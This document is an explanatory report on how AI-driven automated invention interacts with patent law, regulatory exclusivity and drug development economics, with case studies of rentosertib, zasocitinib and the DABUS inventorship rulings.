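# Automated Invention by AI, Patent Law and the Incentive to Develop Medicines

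## How patents and other exclusive rights protect a new medicine

A patent is a government-granted right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention for a limited time. Drug companies rely on patents more than almost any other industry because a new medicine costs a great deal to test and usually very little to copy. AI systems now do part of the inventing by proposing new molecules, and they may soon do so cheaply and in very large numbers. Lawyers call it automated invention when machines produce useful solutions at scale with little human thought behind each one. Automated invention challenges two old rules of patent law, one about who counts as an inventor and one against patenting the obvious, and it reopens the economic debate over whether to grant exclusive rights at all. How strongly it does so depends on how medicines are protected today.

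A new medicine gets protection from two agencies at different times. The patent office grants patents early, based on a written description. The drug regulator, which in the United States is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), grants regulatory exclusivity on the day it approves the medicine. For a fixed period, the regulator will not accept or approve certain competing copies, whether or not a patent exists.

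### What an inventor must show

A patent lasts 20 years from the date of filing. In return, the inventor gives up secrecy. The patent office normally publishes the application after 18 months, and once the term ends anyone may use what it describes. A patent gives only the right to exclude others, so a company with a patent on a drug still cannot sell the drug until the regulator approves it. The most valuable patent for a medicine is the compound patent, which covers the molecule itself, whatever doctors use it for. Companies also patent tablet formulations, manufacturing methods and particular uses, but rivals can often work around those patents.

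Under US law, the inventor must be a human being who formed a complete idea of the invention, a step called conception. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Patent Law* (2026) explains that the Patent Act makes any "new and useful" process, machine, manufacture or composition of matter eligible for a patent. A drug molecule is a composition of matter, but it must also meet the requirements of novelty, utility, enablement and non-obviousness.

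Novelty means that the invention is not already in the prior art, which is everything public on the relevant date. If a student describes a compound in a thesis and the university library catalogues it, nobody can afterwards patent that compound, even if no one ever opened the thesis and the student did not know the compound might treat asthma. Judges apply the rule strictly. In *Beyond the Pharmaceutical Patent Arms Race* (2026), a legal and statistical study of American drug patents, Durvasula and Ouellette describe a case in which the Federal Circuit, the court that hears US patent appeals, refused a patent on using a particular drug to prevent strokes. It refused because an earlier article had described the design of a trial of the same drug in stroke-prone patients, even though nobody knew at the time whether the drug worked.

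The utility requirement for a patent is easy to meet. According to the US patent office's manual for examiners, no federal court has ever required data from human trials to support a claimed medical use. A company that is ready to begin human trials has generally shown enough evidence of utility.

In exchange for a patent, an inventor must disclose enough for a person skilled in the field to make and use the invention without undue experimentation. This requirement is called enablement. For a new tablet, the application usually includes a method for synthesising the molecule, some results from cells or animals, and an indication of the dose.

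The fourth test, obviousness, depends mainly on the skilled person, an imaginary ordinary practitioner of the field. An invention fails if this person, knowing all the relevant prior art, would have found it obvious. (European patent offices call the requirement inventive step.) The standard example is *KSR* (2007), in which the Supreme Court considered a patent on an adjustable car pedal with an electronic sensor mounted on a fixed pivot. Adjustable pedals and sensors already existed. The Court asked whether a pedal designer of ordinary skill, starting from the closest existing pedal, would have seen a benefit in adding a sensor at the fixed pivot. It decided that the designer would have, and held the patent invalid. Klarquist's *Obviousness (Sec. 103)*, a law firm's digest of the rulings, quotes the Court's description of this designer as "a person of ordinary creativity, not an automaton".

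*KSR* also held that an invention that was "obvious to try" counts as obvious when there is market pressure to solve a problem and the skilled person faces a finite number of identified, predictable options. Two years later, the Federal Circuit held that an "obvious to try" invention is not obvious if the researcher would have had to vary every parameter blindly or explore a new approach with only general guidance. New molecules have tended to count as non-obvious, because chemists could make an enormous number of compounds and a small change to a good one can ruin it. In disputes over a compound, judges generally start by asking which known molecule a chemist would have picked to improve, and why.

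### From molecule to pharmacy

A typical new asthma tablet goes through discovery and then development. In discovery, biologists choose a protein that seems to drive the disease, and chemists screen compounds against it and improve the best ones until a single candidate remains. In development, toxicologists first test the candidate in animals, and if the results look acceptable, the company starts testing it in people. Phase 1 trials usually enrol a few dozen healthy volunteers to find out what dose the body tolerates. Phase 2 trials enrol patients, perhaps a few hundred, and give the first good evidence of whether the drug works. Phase 3 trials compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands more patients. The regulator's reviewers then review the evidence.

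*Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors* (2021), from the US trade association Biotechnology Innovation Organization, reports how long clinical programmes took between 2011 and 2020 and how many advanced. *How to Improve R&D Productivity* (2010), by Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly, is still a common reference for the earlier stages and for spending. It draws on benchmarks from large firms. Its dollar figures are in 2008 prices, so they are a better guide to the proportions of spending than to current budgets.

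| Stage | Typical length | Spending on one candidate | Share that moves on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 4.5 years | $13.5 million | 51% |
| Animal tests | 1 year | $5 million | 69% |
| Phase 1 | 2.3 years | $15 million | 52% |
| Phase 2 | 3.6 years | $40 million | 29% |
| Phase 3 | 3.3 years | $150 million | 58% |
| Regulator's review | 1.3 years | $40 million | 91% |

The first two rows and all the spending figures come from Paul and colleagues, and the rest come from the trade association. Multiplying the last four percentages gives about 8 medicines for every 100 candidates that enter phase 1. Durvasula and Ouellette use the rounder figure that 90% of clinical trials fail. Phase 2 has the highest failure rate, which makes sense because that is when a plausible theory of a disease is first tested in patients.

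Failures also make each approved medicine more expensive. On these figures, a successful candidate costs about $245 million from phase 1 to approval. But only 8 in 100 candidates that enter phase 1 are approved, so a company has to start with roughly 13 to get one approval. Spending on the other 12 before they fail brings the total to nearly $790 million, not counting discovery and animal tests.

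Published estimates of the full cost of a new drug vary about threefold. DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen (2016), in *Innovation in the Pharmaceutical Industry*, estimated $2.6 billion in 2013 dollars. Wouters, McKee and Luyten (2020), in *Estimated Research and Development Investment Needed to Bring a New Medicine to Market*, estimated a median of $985 million and a mean of $1.3 billion. Sertkaya and colleagues (2024), in *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*, estimated a mean of $879 million.

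Part of the gap comes from whose drugs were sampled. DiMasi and his colleagues used confidential figures from ten companies, which outsiders cannot check. Wouters and his colleagues used public financial filings, which are easiest to find for small firms with few products. The larger part comes from which costs are counted. Sertkaya and colleagues show this within a single study: $173 million is the mean spending on the drug that succeeds, $516 million includes the failures, and $879 million also includes the cost of capital, the return investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited. The cost of capital is a real cost, but it is very sensitive to the rate of return assumed. At the 10.5% a year that DiMasi and his colleagues chose, a dollar spent ten years before approval counts as $2.71. Almost half of their $2.6 billion estimate is cost of capital, so it is wrong to quote that figure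 as money spent, which they estimated at $1.4 billion.

### How trials use up the patent

The novelty rule all but forces companies to file for patents long before they know whether a drug works. Since 2007 US law has required the sponsors of most drug trials after phase 1 to register them publicly within 21 days of enrolling the first participant. The registry posts each entry within about a week, and challengers increasingly use these entries as prior art against the same company's later patents. A confidential contract can also invalidate a patent. The drug company Helsinn lost its patents on a formulation for the side effects of chemotherapy because it had signed a confidential supply deal, conditional on FDA approval, before it filed.

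The patent term therefore usually starts running before clinical trials begin. Durvasula and Ouellette found trial start dates for 364 drugs, and for all but six of them the company had filed at least one patent before trials began. On average, the earliest patent was filed 26 months before trials began.

For the asthma tablet, trials begin a little over two years after the company files its patent application. The three phases take 9.2 years and the review takes 1.3, which together use up more than half the patent term. Approval comes 12.7 years after filing, with 7.3 years of the patent left.

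The Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984, which also created the modern approval route for generic copies, restores some of this time by letting the owner extend one patent per medicine. The extension equals half of the testing time plus all of the review time, but it cannot exceed five years or leave more than 14 years of patent life after approval. Time before the patent was granted does not count, nor do periods when the company failed to act with reasonable diligence. For the tablet, half of the 9.2 years of testing plus the 1.3 years of review comes to 5.9 years, so the extension is capped at five years and protection lasts 12.3 years from approval.

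The two limits affect drugs differently depending on how long their trials take. If a company tests an antiviral for five years, starting two years after filing, and the review takes one more, the drug reaches the market with 12 years left on its patent. The formula would add three and a half years, but the 14-year ceiling allows only two. A drug to prevent dementia that needs 14 years of trials, with the same start date and review time, would reach the market with three years left and gain the maximum five, for a total of eight, so restoration reduces the disadvantage of long trials but doesn't remove it.

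The EU achieves a similar result with the supplementary protection certificate, which can extend protection by up to five years, but not beyond 15 years after the first European approval.

### Regulatory exclusivity

The exclusivity periods granted by the regulator start at approval, so slow trials do not shorten them. They run at the same time as the patents and do not extend them. They matter most when the patents are weak, missing or close to expiry.

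In the United States, a new chemical entity, a drug whose active ingredient the FDA has never approved, gets five years of exclusivity. During that time, a generic manufacturer cannot submit an application that relies on the original company's trials, although it can do so after four years if it challenges a patent. Biologics, which are large molecules such as antibodies that living cells produce, get 12 years before the FDA may approve a near-copy, called a biosimilar. An orphan drug, one for a rare disease, gets seven years. Unlike the five-year exclusivity, orphan exclusivity blocks a rival with the same drug for the same disease even if the rival runs its own trials. Companies can get six more months by testing a drug in children.

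A small-molecule drug with no patent would therefore be protected from copies in the US for five years, plus the time the FDA took to review the first one.

Europe has been more generous to ordinary drugs, and will remain so under a reform that the European Parliament approved on 25 November 2026. The existing scheme gives eight years of data protection, during which makers of copies cannot rely on the original trial data, then two years of market protection, during which they can obtain approval but not sell. A valuable new use can add one more year. According to Baker McKenzie's *EU pharma package* (2025), the reform cuts market protection to one year but allows up to two one-year extensions. Data protection stays at eight years, although the European Commission had wanted to cut it to six.

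The new scheme cuts the guaranteed period from ten years to nine, but companies can earn up to two more, for a maximum of 11. According to the Council of the EU's *The pharma package*, one extra year goes to medicines that address an unmet medical need or meet other conditions, such as trials against an existing treatment, and another to medicines that gain an additional use. Orphan medicines currently have ten years of market exclusivity; in future the most innovative can have up to 11. Companies that develop certain new antibiotics may also receive a voucher for an extra year of protection, which they can use on any of their products or sell.

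The new EU pharmaceutical laws will enter into force on 23 December 2026, and most of their provisions will apply from December 2028, according to *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), a notice from EPTRI, a European network for research on children's medicines.

### How long a medicine really goes without a copy

A generic manufacturer can show the FDA that its tablet delivers the same ingredient to the body in the same way, without repeating the clinical trials. It must also address each patent that the original company has listed in the Orange Book, an FDA register. It can wait for a patent to expire, or declare that the patent is invalid or that its own product does not infringe. If the patent owner promptly sues over such a declaration, the FDA normally delays final approval for up to 30 months. Manufacturers still have a strong reason to challenge patents, because the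 first to do so can win 180 days as the only generic on the market.

Patent owners and challengers have both responded to these incentives. In 1990 the median new small-molecule drug had one patent with 15 claims, the numbered statements that define what a patent covers. By 2014 it had seven patents and 141 claims. Of the drugs the FDA approved in 1985–87, 22% faced at least one patent challenge, compared with 55% of those approved in 2000–02.

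Durvasula and Ouellette measured effective exclusivity, the years between a drug's approval and the arrival of its first copy, for small-molecule drugs that the FDA approved from 1985 to 2014. It barely changed over the period and, if anything, fell slightly. The average is below 15 years, roughly in line with the 12.3 years that the asthma tablet gets from its extended compound patent alone. They describe an arms race in which the effects of more patents and more lawsuits have offset each other.

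Two lung drugs show how patents protect a medicine from generic copies. Singulair, for asthma, had a single patent. The FDA approved the drug in 1998 and approved a generic in 2012, on the day the patent expired. It approved Esbriet, for scarring of the lungs, in 2014. Esbriet eventually had 20 patents, which on paper gave it almost 19 years of protection, but a generic was on sale after eight.

Other researchers have reported much longer monopolies. The legal scholar Robin Feldman examined 236 drugs with especially high spending and found an average of 19 years. But Feldman counted protection on paper, without subtracting patents that challengers defeat, and Esbriet shows that this can overstate how long a monopoly lasts. Durvasula and Ouellette's measure is also imperfect because it treats FDA approval of a generic as the start of competition. They date the first approval linked to Esbriet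 to 2019, three years before anyone could buy the copy. They also leave out reformulations of older drugs, where extensions may be worse. The study cannot fully rule out that these gaps have widened over time, which would weaken its claim that the average has held steady.

Although the average has stayed steady, the time a drug spends without a copy varies widely. In a sample of about 780 drugs, 60 had more than 20 years without a copy and 121 had less than seven. Durvasula and Ouellette found no relationship between the size of a drug's patent portfolio and the quality rating that French health authorities gave it. Drugs that spent longer in development also did not have significantly more patents to make up for the lost time. All of this evidence concerns small molecules and rests on Orange Book data, which has no equivalent for biologics. Separate estimates suggest that biologics have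 even larger patent portfolios.

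## What automated invention is and how far it has come

Patents and regulatory exclusivity protect a molecule that somebody already thinks is worth testing. Automated invention changes how people find that molecule, but those who disagree about how far it has come are often measuring different things. It helps to distinguish how much of the idea comes from the machine, how much each additional candidate costs, and how many candidates the machine can produce.

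A system can do well on one measure of automated invention and badly on others. If software supplies the whole structure of a drug but the project still takes years and a large laboratory, most of the idea came from the software, but the project took about as much time and money as usual. If a program lists a million small variations on a known drug, it has produced a lot of candidates, but the idea came from whoever found the original.

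### Measuring the machine's contribution, cost and output

An invention is AI-assisted or AI-generated depending on how much of the idea came from the machine. In an AI-assisted invention, people use AI but form the idea of the solution themselves. For example, a chemist might draw a new molecule and ask a model to predict whether it will dissolve in water. In an AI-generated invention, the machine produces the solution before any person has formed the idea, as when a chemist asks for anything that blocks a certain protein and the software returns a structure nobody had drawn. Real projects often fall in between, because a team may take the machine's structure and change a third of it.

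King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, grades systems by how much of the scientific work they do. An assistant searches papers or analyses data under close direction. An agentic system plans and carries out a chain of computational steps. A self-driving laboratory chooses, runs and analyses physical experiments within a set domain. An "AI Scientist" also forms hypotheses and revises them based on the results. King's own robot Adam did all of this for yeast genetics in the 2000s, and its successor Eve screened compounds for early drug discovery. Attempts to automate science therefore predate today's language models, though the newer systems can be far more general.

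The cost of one more drug candidate depends on how far it has been developed. Generating another structure on a computer costs almost nothing. Making and testing the molecule costs more, and reaching one good enough for formal safety tests in animals costs more still. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development*, a review, repeats an estimate of about $150,000 to reach the candidate for the lung drug rentosertib, compared with the $13.5 million that Paul and his colleagues allowed for ordinary discovery. The review warns that the industry reported this figure itself. It looks too low to be a full cost. The drug's developer, Insilico Medicine, typically makes and tests 60 to 200 molecules per project, so $150,000 would come to between $750 and $2,500 a molecule, with very little left for animal studies or salaries.

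The number of candidates also depends on the stage at which one counts them. A generative model can produce structures continuously, but few become drug candidates. Insilico Medicine reports that it nominated 22 candidates between 2021 and 2024, taking 12 to 18 months each on average, compared with two and a half to four years in traditional discovery. That is a lot for one firm of its kind, but still a small number overall.

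### How software designs a molecule

Most medicines work by attaching to a protein and changing what it does. A typical generative project goes round the following loop.

1. Choose a target. Software ranks genes by how strongly the evidence ties each one to the disease. The evidence includes gene activity in diseased tissue, maps of which proteins interact, and the text of papers, grants and trial records.
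2. Describe the pocket. Chemists take the protein's three-dimensional structure, pick a cavity for the drug to fill and specify some of the contacts it should make there.
3. Generate structures. A generative model has learned from large collections of known molecules which arrangements of atoms are plausible. It produces new ones, steered towards the chosen pocket.
4. Score them. Other models predict how tightly each molecule will bind, whether it will dissolve, whether it looks toxic and how hard it will be to make. The scores go back to the generator, which shifts towards whatever scored well.
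5. Make a few. Chemists choose a short list and synthesise it.
6. Test and repeat. Laboratory results show which predictions were wrong, and the team adjusts the models or the constraints and goes round again.

Steps 3 and 4 run entirely on a computer and can repeat thousands of times in a day. Steps 5 and 6 take weeks, because somebody has to work out how to synthesize the molecule, and cells and enzymes take time to react.

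The results depend heavily on how molecules are scored. Suppose a project rates binding and solubility from 0 to 1. A molecule with 0.9 for binding and 0.1 for solubility averages 0.5, the same as a molecule with 0.5 for both, although the first would be useless as a pill. Designers often multiply the scores instead, which gives 0.09 for the first molecule and 0.25 for the second. No formula can correct a bad prediction, however. If the model overestimates the solubility of some unusual family of molecules, a generator optimizing for high scores will tend to produce molecules from that family.

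### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that typically kills within two to four years of diagnosis. Esbriet, the drug with 20 patents, is one of the two standard treatments, which slow the loss of lung function but do not restore it.

Ren, Aliper and colleagues (2024), in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, describe how Insilico found the drug. People chose the disease and gave PandaOmics, the company's target-finding software, data from patients' tissue, interaction maps and scientific text. They had checked the method by training the models on data from before a certain date and testing whether the output predicted the targets that drug companies took up afterwards. For this search they restricted the software to kinases, enzymes that switch other proteins on and off, and filtered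 for novelty and for proteins that a small molecule could reach. TNIK ranked first among the top five candidates.

Treating TNIK as a target in this particular lung disease was new, but researchers had studied the protein before. Ren and colleagues cite earlier work connecting TNIK to several of the signalling pathways that drive fibrosis, and cancer researchers had already made TNIK inhibitors and published crystal structures of them in the protein. One of the drug's lead investigators says that nobody had linked TNIK to fibrosis before, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026), but the earlier work on those pathways shows that this is an overstatement.

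The drug molecule's design similarly combined human and machine work. People chose the pocket where kinases hold ATP, their fuel molecule. They also required the drug molecule to form a hydrogen bond with a specific amino acid and to have a greasy group that reached into a cavity at the back. Within those limits, software called Chemistry42 ran 30 generative models in parallel, which shared their structures and scores with one another. The team chose which structures to synthesise based on novelty, ease of manufacture and general medicinal chemistry.

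The first molecules blocked TNIK at very low concentrations but would have made poor medicines. Liver preparations broke them down quickly, they interfered with enzymes that clear other drugs from the body, and they barely dissolved. Another round of optimisation corrected these faults and produced rentosertib. Ren and colleagues report what that round fixed but not who or what proposed each change, so it is unclear how much of the final structure came from chemists and how much from software. Even so, rentosertib is probably the best example so far of a late-stage drug whose target and structure both came largely from a machine.

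#### The trials

Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, says the company identified TNIK at the end of 2019. It had its drug candidate about 18 months later. The company first gave a tiny dose to healthy volunteers in Australia, then ran a phase 1 trial in 78 healthy people in New Zealand and another in China, with no serious safety problems.

Phase 2a, a first small test in patients, ran at 22 sites in China from June 2023 to August 2024. *AI Meets IPF*, an account from the company's side on Springer Nature Research Communities, describes the design. The investigators randomly assigned 71 patients to placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks, and neither patients nor doctors knew who received which. The trial mainly tested safety, but the team also measured forced vital capacity, the volume of air a person can blow out after a full breath, which falls as the disease advances.

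On the top dose, 60 mg once a day, capacity rose by an average of 98.4 mL (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9). On placebo it fell by an average of 20.3 mL (95% confidence interval −116.1 to 75.6). *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI*, a 2026 review, gives about 80 mL as the smallest change that matters to patients, so an effect of this size would matter to them.

It is much less certain that the effect is real. Only 18 patients received the top dose and 17 received placebo. The gap between the two groups is about 119 mL, but a rough calculation from the published intervals puts it between slightly below zero and nearly 250 mL. The review that reported the $150,000 figure describes the 98.4 mL as a statistically significant gain over placebo, but it is a change from the patients' own starting point. The measurements also vary widely. In two patients, the readings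 taken at screening and at the start of treatment differed by more than 600 mL, six times the reported benefit.

Safety was acceptable, though there is some doubt about the top dose, 60 mg. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025) reports serious adverse events in seven of the 18 patients on that dose and three of the 17 on placebo. *TechBio 3.0* reports no treatment-related serious adverse events in the top-dose group. Both can be true if the investigators attributed the events to other causes, but with groups this small, the safety result depends heavily on that judgement. Liver toxicity and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping the drug.

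Insilico decided to skip phase 2b, the larger dose-finding study that usually comes next, and go directly to phase 3 in China, as Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reported. The first patient received a dose in September 2026, according to Insilico Medicine (2026). The trial will compare rentosertib with placebo over 52 weeks in about 320 patients at 47 centres.

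Insilico Medicine expects to enrol the last patient in its Phase III trial of rentosertib in November 2028, see first results in December 2029 and win approval in September 2030 (Proffitt, 2026, *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*). The table compares this timetable with the ordinary stage lengths given earlier. The last two rentosertib rows are plans.

| Step | Ordinary new drug | Rentosertib |
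|---|---|---|
| Start of discovery to candidate | 4.5 years | 1.5 years |
| Candidate to first phase 3 patient | 6.9 years | 5.2 years |
| Phase 3 | 3.3 years | 3.2 years |
| Filing and review | 1.3 years | 0.8 years |
| Total | 16 years | 10.7 years |

If everything goes to plan, rentosertib will take about five years less than an ordinary drug, with faster discovery saving three of those years. The discovery saving falls to between one and two and a half years if the 18 months spent finding the molecule are compared with the two and a half to four years that Insilico itself gives as typical. Most of the other two years in the five-year estimate come from skipping phase 2b, which any company could do with any drug if it were willing to base phase 3 on a 12-week study of 71 people. Software had nothing to do with phase 3 itself, and the table shows no real saving there. Two years also passed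 between the end of phase 2a and the first phase 3 dose, longer than it took to find the molecule.

### Zasocitinib

Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, is closer to the market but much harder to call an AI invention. It blocks TYK2, an enzyme that passes on inflammatory signals. The biotech company Nimbus Therapeutics discovered it, and the Japanese drug company Takeda bought it for $4 billion at the end of 2022, according to BioSpace's *Takeda's $4B Nimbus Bet Pays Off*.

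Zasocitinib's clinical results are strong. In two phase 3 trials, 69% to 71% of patients taking it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, against 11% to 13% on placebo. Takeda then tested it directly against Sotyktu, the first approved TYK2 drug, and skin cleared completely in 35% of patients on zasocitinib and 14% on Sotyktu (pharmaphorum, *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1*, 2026). Zasocitinib had already beaten another approved pill, Otezla. Serious adverse events were rare but more common on zasocitinib (3%) than on Otezla (1.5%) or placebo (under 1%), according to AJMC (2026).

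The FDA is reviewing the application under its faster priority procedure, and Takeda expects a decision in mid-March 2027. Approval would probably bring headlines about the first AI-discovered drug, and World Pharma Today has already called the pill "AI-crafted".

Peter Tummino, Nimbus's head of research and development, disagrees and would not apply the label "first AI-approved drug" to a molecule that the company found in 2020, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The company assessed more than 13,000 compounds by combining machine learning with physics-based simulations of how molecules bind. These simulations calculate binding from the forces between atoms without needing to learn from examples, so many chemists would classify them as ordinary computational chemistry. TYK2 was also a well-known target that other companies were pursuing. By the time Sotyktu won approval in 2022, Nimbus had been working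 on its own inhibitor for a decade, according to BioPharma Dive.

By the measures above, zasocitinib is an AI-assisted invention. People chose the target, and software helped them sort through a large but finite set of compounds. The machine's share of the idea was modest, and nothing suggests the project was unusually quick or cheap. Those who want to count it as an AI drug reasonably argue that a label reserved for drugs with no human design would exclude nearly everything, including rentosertib. Either way, an approval in March would be weak evidence for automated invention, because it would mostly show that a decade of good computational chemistry on a known target can lead to an approved drug.

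### How AI-derived drugs do in trials

The FDA had not approved any drug that AI discovered or designed by November 2026, when AIAIAI.FYI last updated its tracker. Besides zasocitinib and rentosertib, the late-stage candidates include GB-0895, an antibody for severe asthma that patients would inject every six months. Its developer, Generate Biomedicines, says it used AI to optimise the antibody to bind tightly and last a long time in the body. The company is recruiting for two phase 3 trials of 786 people each, with main results due in late 2028 or early 2029.

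Some candidates have already failed. The Japanese company Sumitomo dropped DSP-1181, a drug for obsessive-compulsive disorder, after phase 1. Its developers had promoted it in 2020 as the first AI-designed molecule to reach human trials. An eczema treatment from the British company BenevolentAI failed in phase 2a in 2023. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that Verge Genomics' drug for the nerve disease ALS also did not get past an early trial.

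Most drugs fail, so a few failures among AI-discovered drugs mean little, and comparing success rates is more useful. The most cited count, *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?* (Jayatunga and colleagues, 2024), covers trials up to 2023. Of 24 AI-discovered molecules that had completed phase 1, 21 (88%) succeeded, compared with 52% of drugs ordinarily. Of ten that had completed phase 2, four (40%) succeeded, compared with 29% ordinarily.

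These samples are very small. The phase 1 result is compatible with a true success rate from about 68% to 97%, so the advantage over 52% is probably real. For phase 2, the range is 12% to 74%, which is so wide that the result is almost uninformative. The comparison is also loose, because the count includes drugs for which AI found only the target or a new use, and because companies that build their business on AI have their own reasons for advancing a molecule.

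AJMC reports that Zhavoronkov and his colleagues themselves accept that AI-discovered drugs have failed in phase 2 trials about as often as other drugs. This makes sense, because phase 2 trials usually fail when the theory of the disease is wrong. Models have much less data on that than on the chemistry that decides whether people tolerate a drug, which is plentiful.

If 88% of candidates passed phase 1 and later success rates stayed the same, about 13 of every 100 candidates would reach approval instead of 8. The later rates might fall, though, because some of the extra molecules that get through phase 1 could be safe drugs that target the wrong protein.

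All these figures also describe old technology. Nimbus identified zasocitinib in 2020 and Insilico had its rentosertib candidate by 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Drugs designed by today's far stronger models will not have phase 3 results for years, so clinical results cannot yet confirm or refute claims about what these models can do.

### Where the checking is fast

Outside medicine, some inventions go from idea to use in months, because a computer can check them. AlphaEvolve, a system Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses language models to propose changes to a program, runs and scores each version, and builds on the best ones. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method Volker Strassen published in 1969. It wrote a scheduling rule that recovers about 0.7% of the computing capacity in Google's data centres.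 It also made one of the calculations used to train Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut their total training time by 1%, and proposed simplifying a circuit in one of the company's AI chips.

AlphaEvolve uses nearly the same loop as AI drug design. In both, a model proposes candidates, a scorer rates them, and the good ones seed the next round. But AlphaEvolve's score directly measures whether an invention works, since a new program works if it gives the right answer and runs faster. A drug designer's score is a prediction about the human body, and checking it means giving the drug to people and waiting.

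### Forecasts of faster medicine

Some prominent people still expect AI to speed up medical progress enormously. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei argued in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that powerful AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis suggested in a 2025 television interview that the end of disease might be within reach in about a decade. King describes a more specific goal, the Nobel Turing Challenge, which is to build systems by 2050 that can make Nobel-quality discoveries, and considers progress ahead of schedule. Amodei and Hassabis both lead companies that sell AI, which is a reason to examine their claims closely but not to dismiss them.

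The usual reply is that trials, biology and regulation determine how long drug development takes. Zhavoronkov, who has as much reason as anyone to promote AI, says in Proffitt's report that AI takes a project to a candidate in 9 to 18 months, but after that "you're moving with the speed of traffic". The ordinary figures support him, since a drug that took no time to discover would still need 11.5 years of testing and review. Even if a perfect drug designer were switched on today, its first ordinary approvals would come in 2038.

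Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow largely because they have to evaluate drugs that barely work, and that better drugs would need smaller and shorter trials. The mathematics of trial size supports him. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, a trial needs roughly 16σ²/δ² patients in each group, where δ is the size of the effect and σ is the standard deviation of patients' outcomes. Doubling the effect therefore cuts the number of patients to a quarter.

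Zasocitinib is a good test of the argument because its effect is very large. With 70% of patients responding to the drug and 12% to placebo, a dozen or so patients in each group would usually be enough to show that it works. Takeda's results cover nearly 3,000 patients. The trials also had to compare zasocitinib with rival drugs and look for harm, and telling a 3% rate of serious side effects from a 1% rate takes more than 750 patients in each group. A more effective drug therefore shortens testing for efficacy but does much less to shorten testing for safety.

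Lung fibrosis advances slowly, so patients in the next rentosertib trial will take the drug for a year. Insilico plans to spend more than two years enrolling them. It ran the earlier trial in China partly because the country has many patients and enrols them quickly, according to GEN.

The Covid-19 vaccines are the best counterexample. BioNTech and Pfizer went from a published virus sequence to emergency authorisation in the US in 11 months, including a trial of more than 40,000 people. Development can move this fast when governments pay up front, regulators review data as they arrive and an epidemic spreads quickly enough to produce trial results within weeks. Few diseases produce results that quickly. Regulators can go faster than they usually do, but review takes up only 1.3 of the 16 years.

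A century of progress in a decade would therefore have to come mainly from running many more trials at once, since each trial can shrink only so far. Cheap drug candidates make that possible in principle, but they also increase competition for patients. Twenty new drugs for the same lung disease, each with a trial like rentosertib's, would need 6,400 patients, all recruited from the same clinics.

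## Who is the inventor when a machine finds the answer

Every patent application has to name an inventor. Companies rarely had trouble with this while chemists drew the molecules themselves. Software that supplies a structure nobody had thought of raises two questions that people often confuse. One is whether a company may name the machine as the inventor. The other is how much a person must have contributed to count as the inventor. Courts almost everywhere have ruled out naming the machine. The second question matters more for medicines, because drug companies name their chemists and have no particular wish to name their software, but courts have said far less about it.

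### The DABUS applications

Stephen Thaler, an American who develops AI systems, set out to make courts decide whether a machine can be an inventor. From 2018 he applied in many countries for patents on two products, a food or drink container and a light for attracting attention in an emergency. He listed his AI system, DABUS, as the inventor. Patent offices normally accept whatever name an applicant gives, so Thaler could probably have avoided the dispute by naming himself, but he insisted that he had contributed nothing to either idea. The American and British offices did not challenge this, so the courts there assumed it was true and never examined whether DABUS had worked on its own.

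The US case depended on the Patent Act's definition of an inventor as the "individual" who invented or discovered the thing claimed. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Federal Circuit started from a Supreme Court ruling that "individual" in a statute normally means a human being, and found nothing in the Patent Act to suggest otherwise. The Act refers to an inventor as "himself or herself" and never as "itself". It also requires a sworn statement of the inventor's belief, which Thaler had supplied on DABUS's behalf. Thaler pointed to the section on obviousness, under which the way an invention was made does not count against it, but the judges replied that this section does not concern who may be an inventor. He also argued that patents on AI inventions would encourage innovation, which the judges called speculative. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

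British judges reached the same result partly by asking who could own the invention. The Patents Act 1977 defines the inventor as the "actual deviser" and lists who may receive a patent: the inventor, somebody with a prior legal right to the invention (usually an employer), or a person who has taken over either's rights. The list ends "and to no other person", so every applicant's right must derive from an inventor. Thaler claimed the right to a patent because he owned the machine. According to the law firm Foot Anstey, he relied on accession, a rule of property under which the owner of a thing also owns its fruits, as a farmer owns the apples on the farm's trees. The Court of Appeal found no general rule that the owner of a machine also owns the intangible things it produces. In *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023), the UK Supreme Court unanimously dismissed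 Thaler's final appeal.

One Court of Appeal judge, Colin Birss, would have let the applications proceed. He agreed that a machine cannot be an inventor, but thought Thaler had done enough by honestly stating what he believed, and that the patent office did not need to decide at that stage whether his claim was sound. The Supreme Court limited its ruling. NIPC Law's *The Supreme Court's Judgment in DABUS* (2023) quotes Lord Kitchin as saying that the appeal did not concern whether the law should protect inventions that machines generate autonomously. Kitchin added that the outcome might well have been different if Thaler had claimed to be the inventor and to have used DABUS as a sophisticated tool.

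The European Patent Office's board of appeal dismissed Thaler's case in December 2021. The board read "inventor" in its ordinary sense, as a person with legal capacity, and reasoned that a machine has no rights to pass on to its owner.

Japanese courts relied on both the wording of the law and the ownership problem. According to a paper that Japan submitted to WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, the Tokyo District Court noted in 2024 that Japan's basic law on intellectual property describes inventions as products of human creative activity. AIPPI's *AI as an Inventor of Patents?* explains that the Intellectual Property High Court then rejected Thaler's claim to the "fruits" of DABUS because DABUS is not a tangible thing that a person can possess. The court left lawmakers to decide whether Japan should protect machine inventions. Japan's Supreme Court dismissed the last appeal on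 4 March 2026, according to SOFTIC, a Japanese centre for software law.

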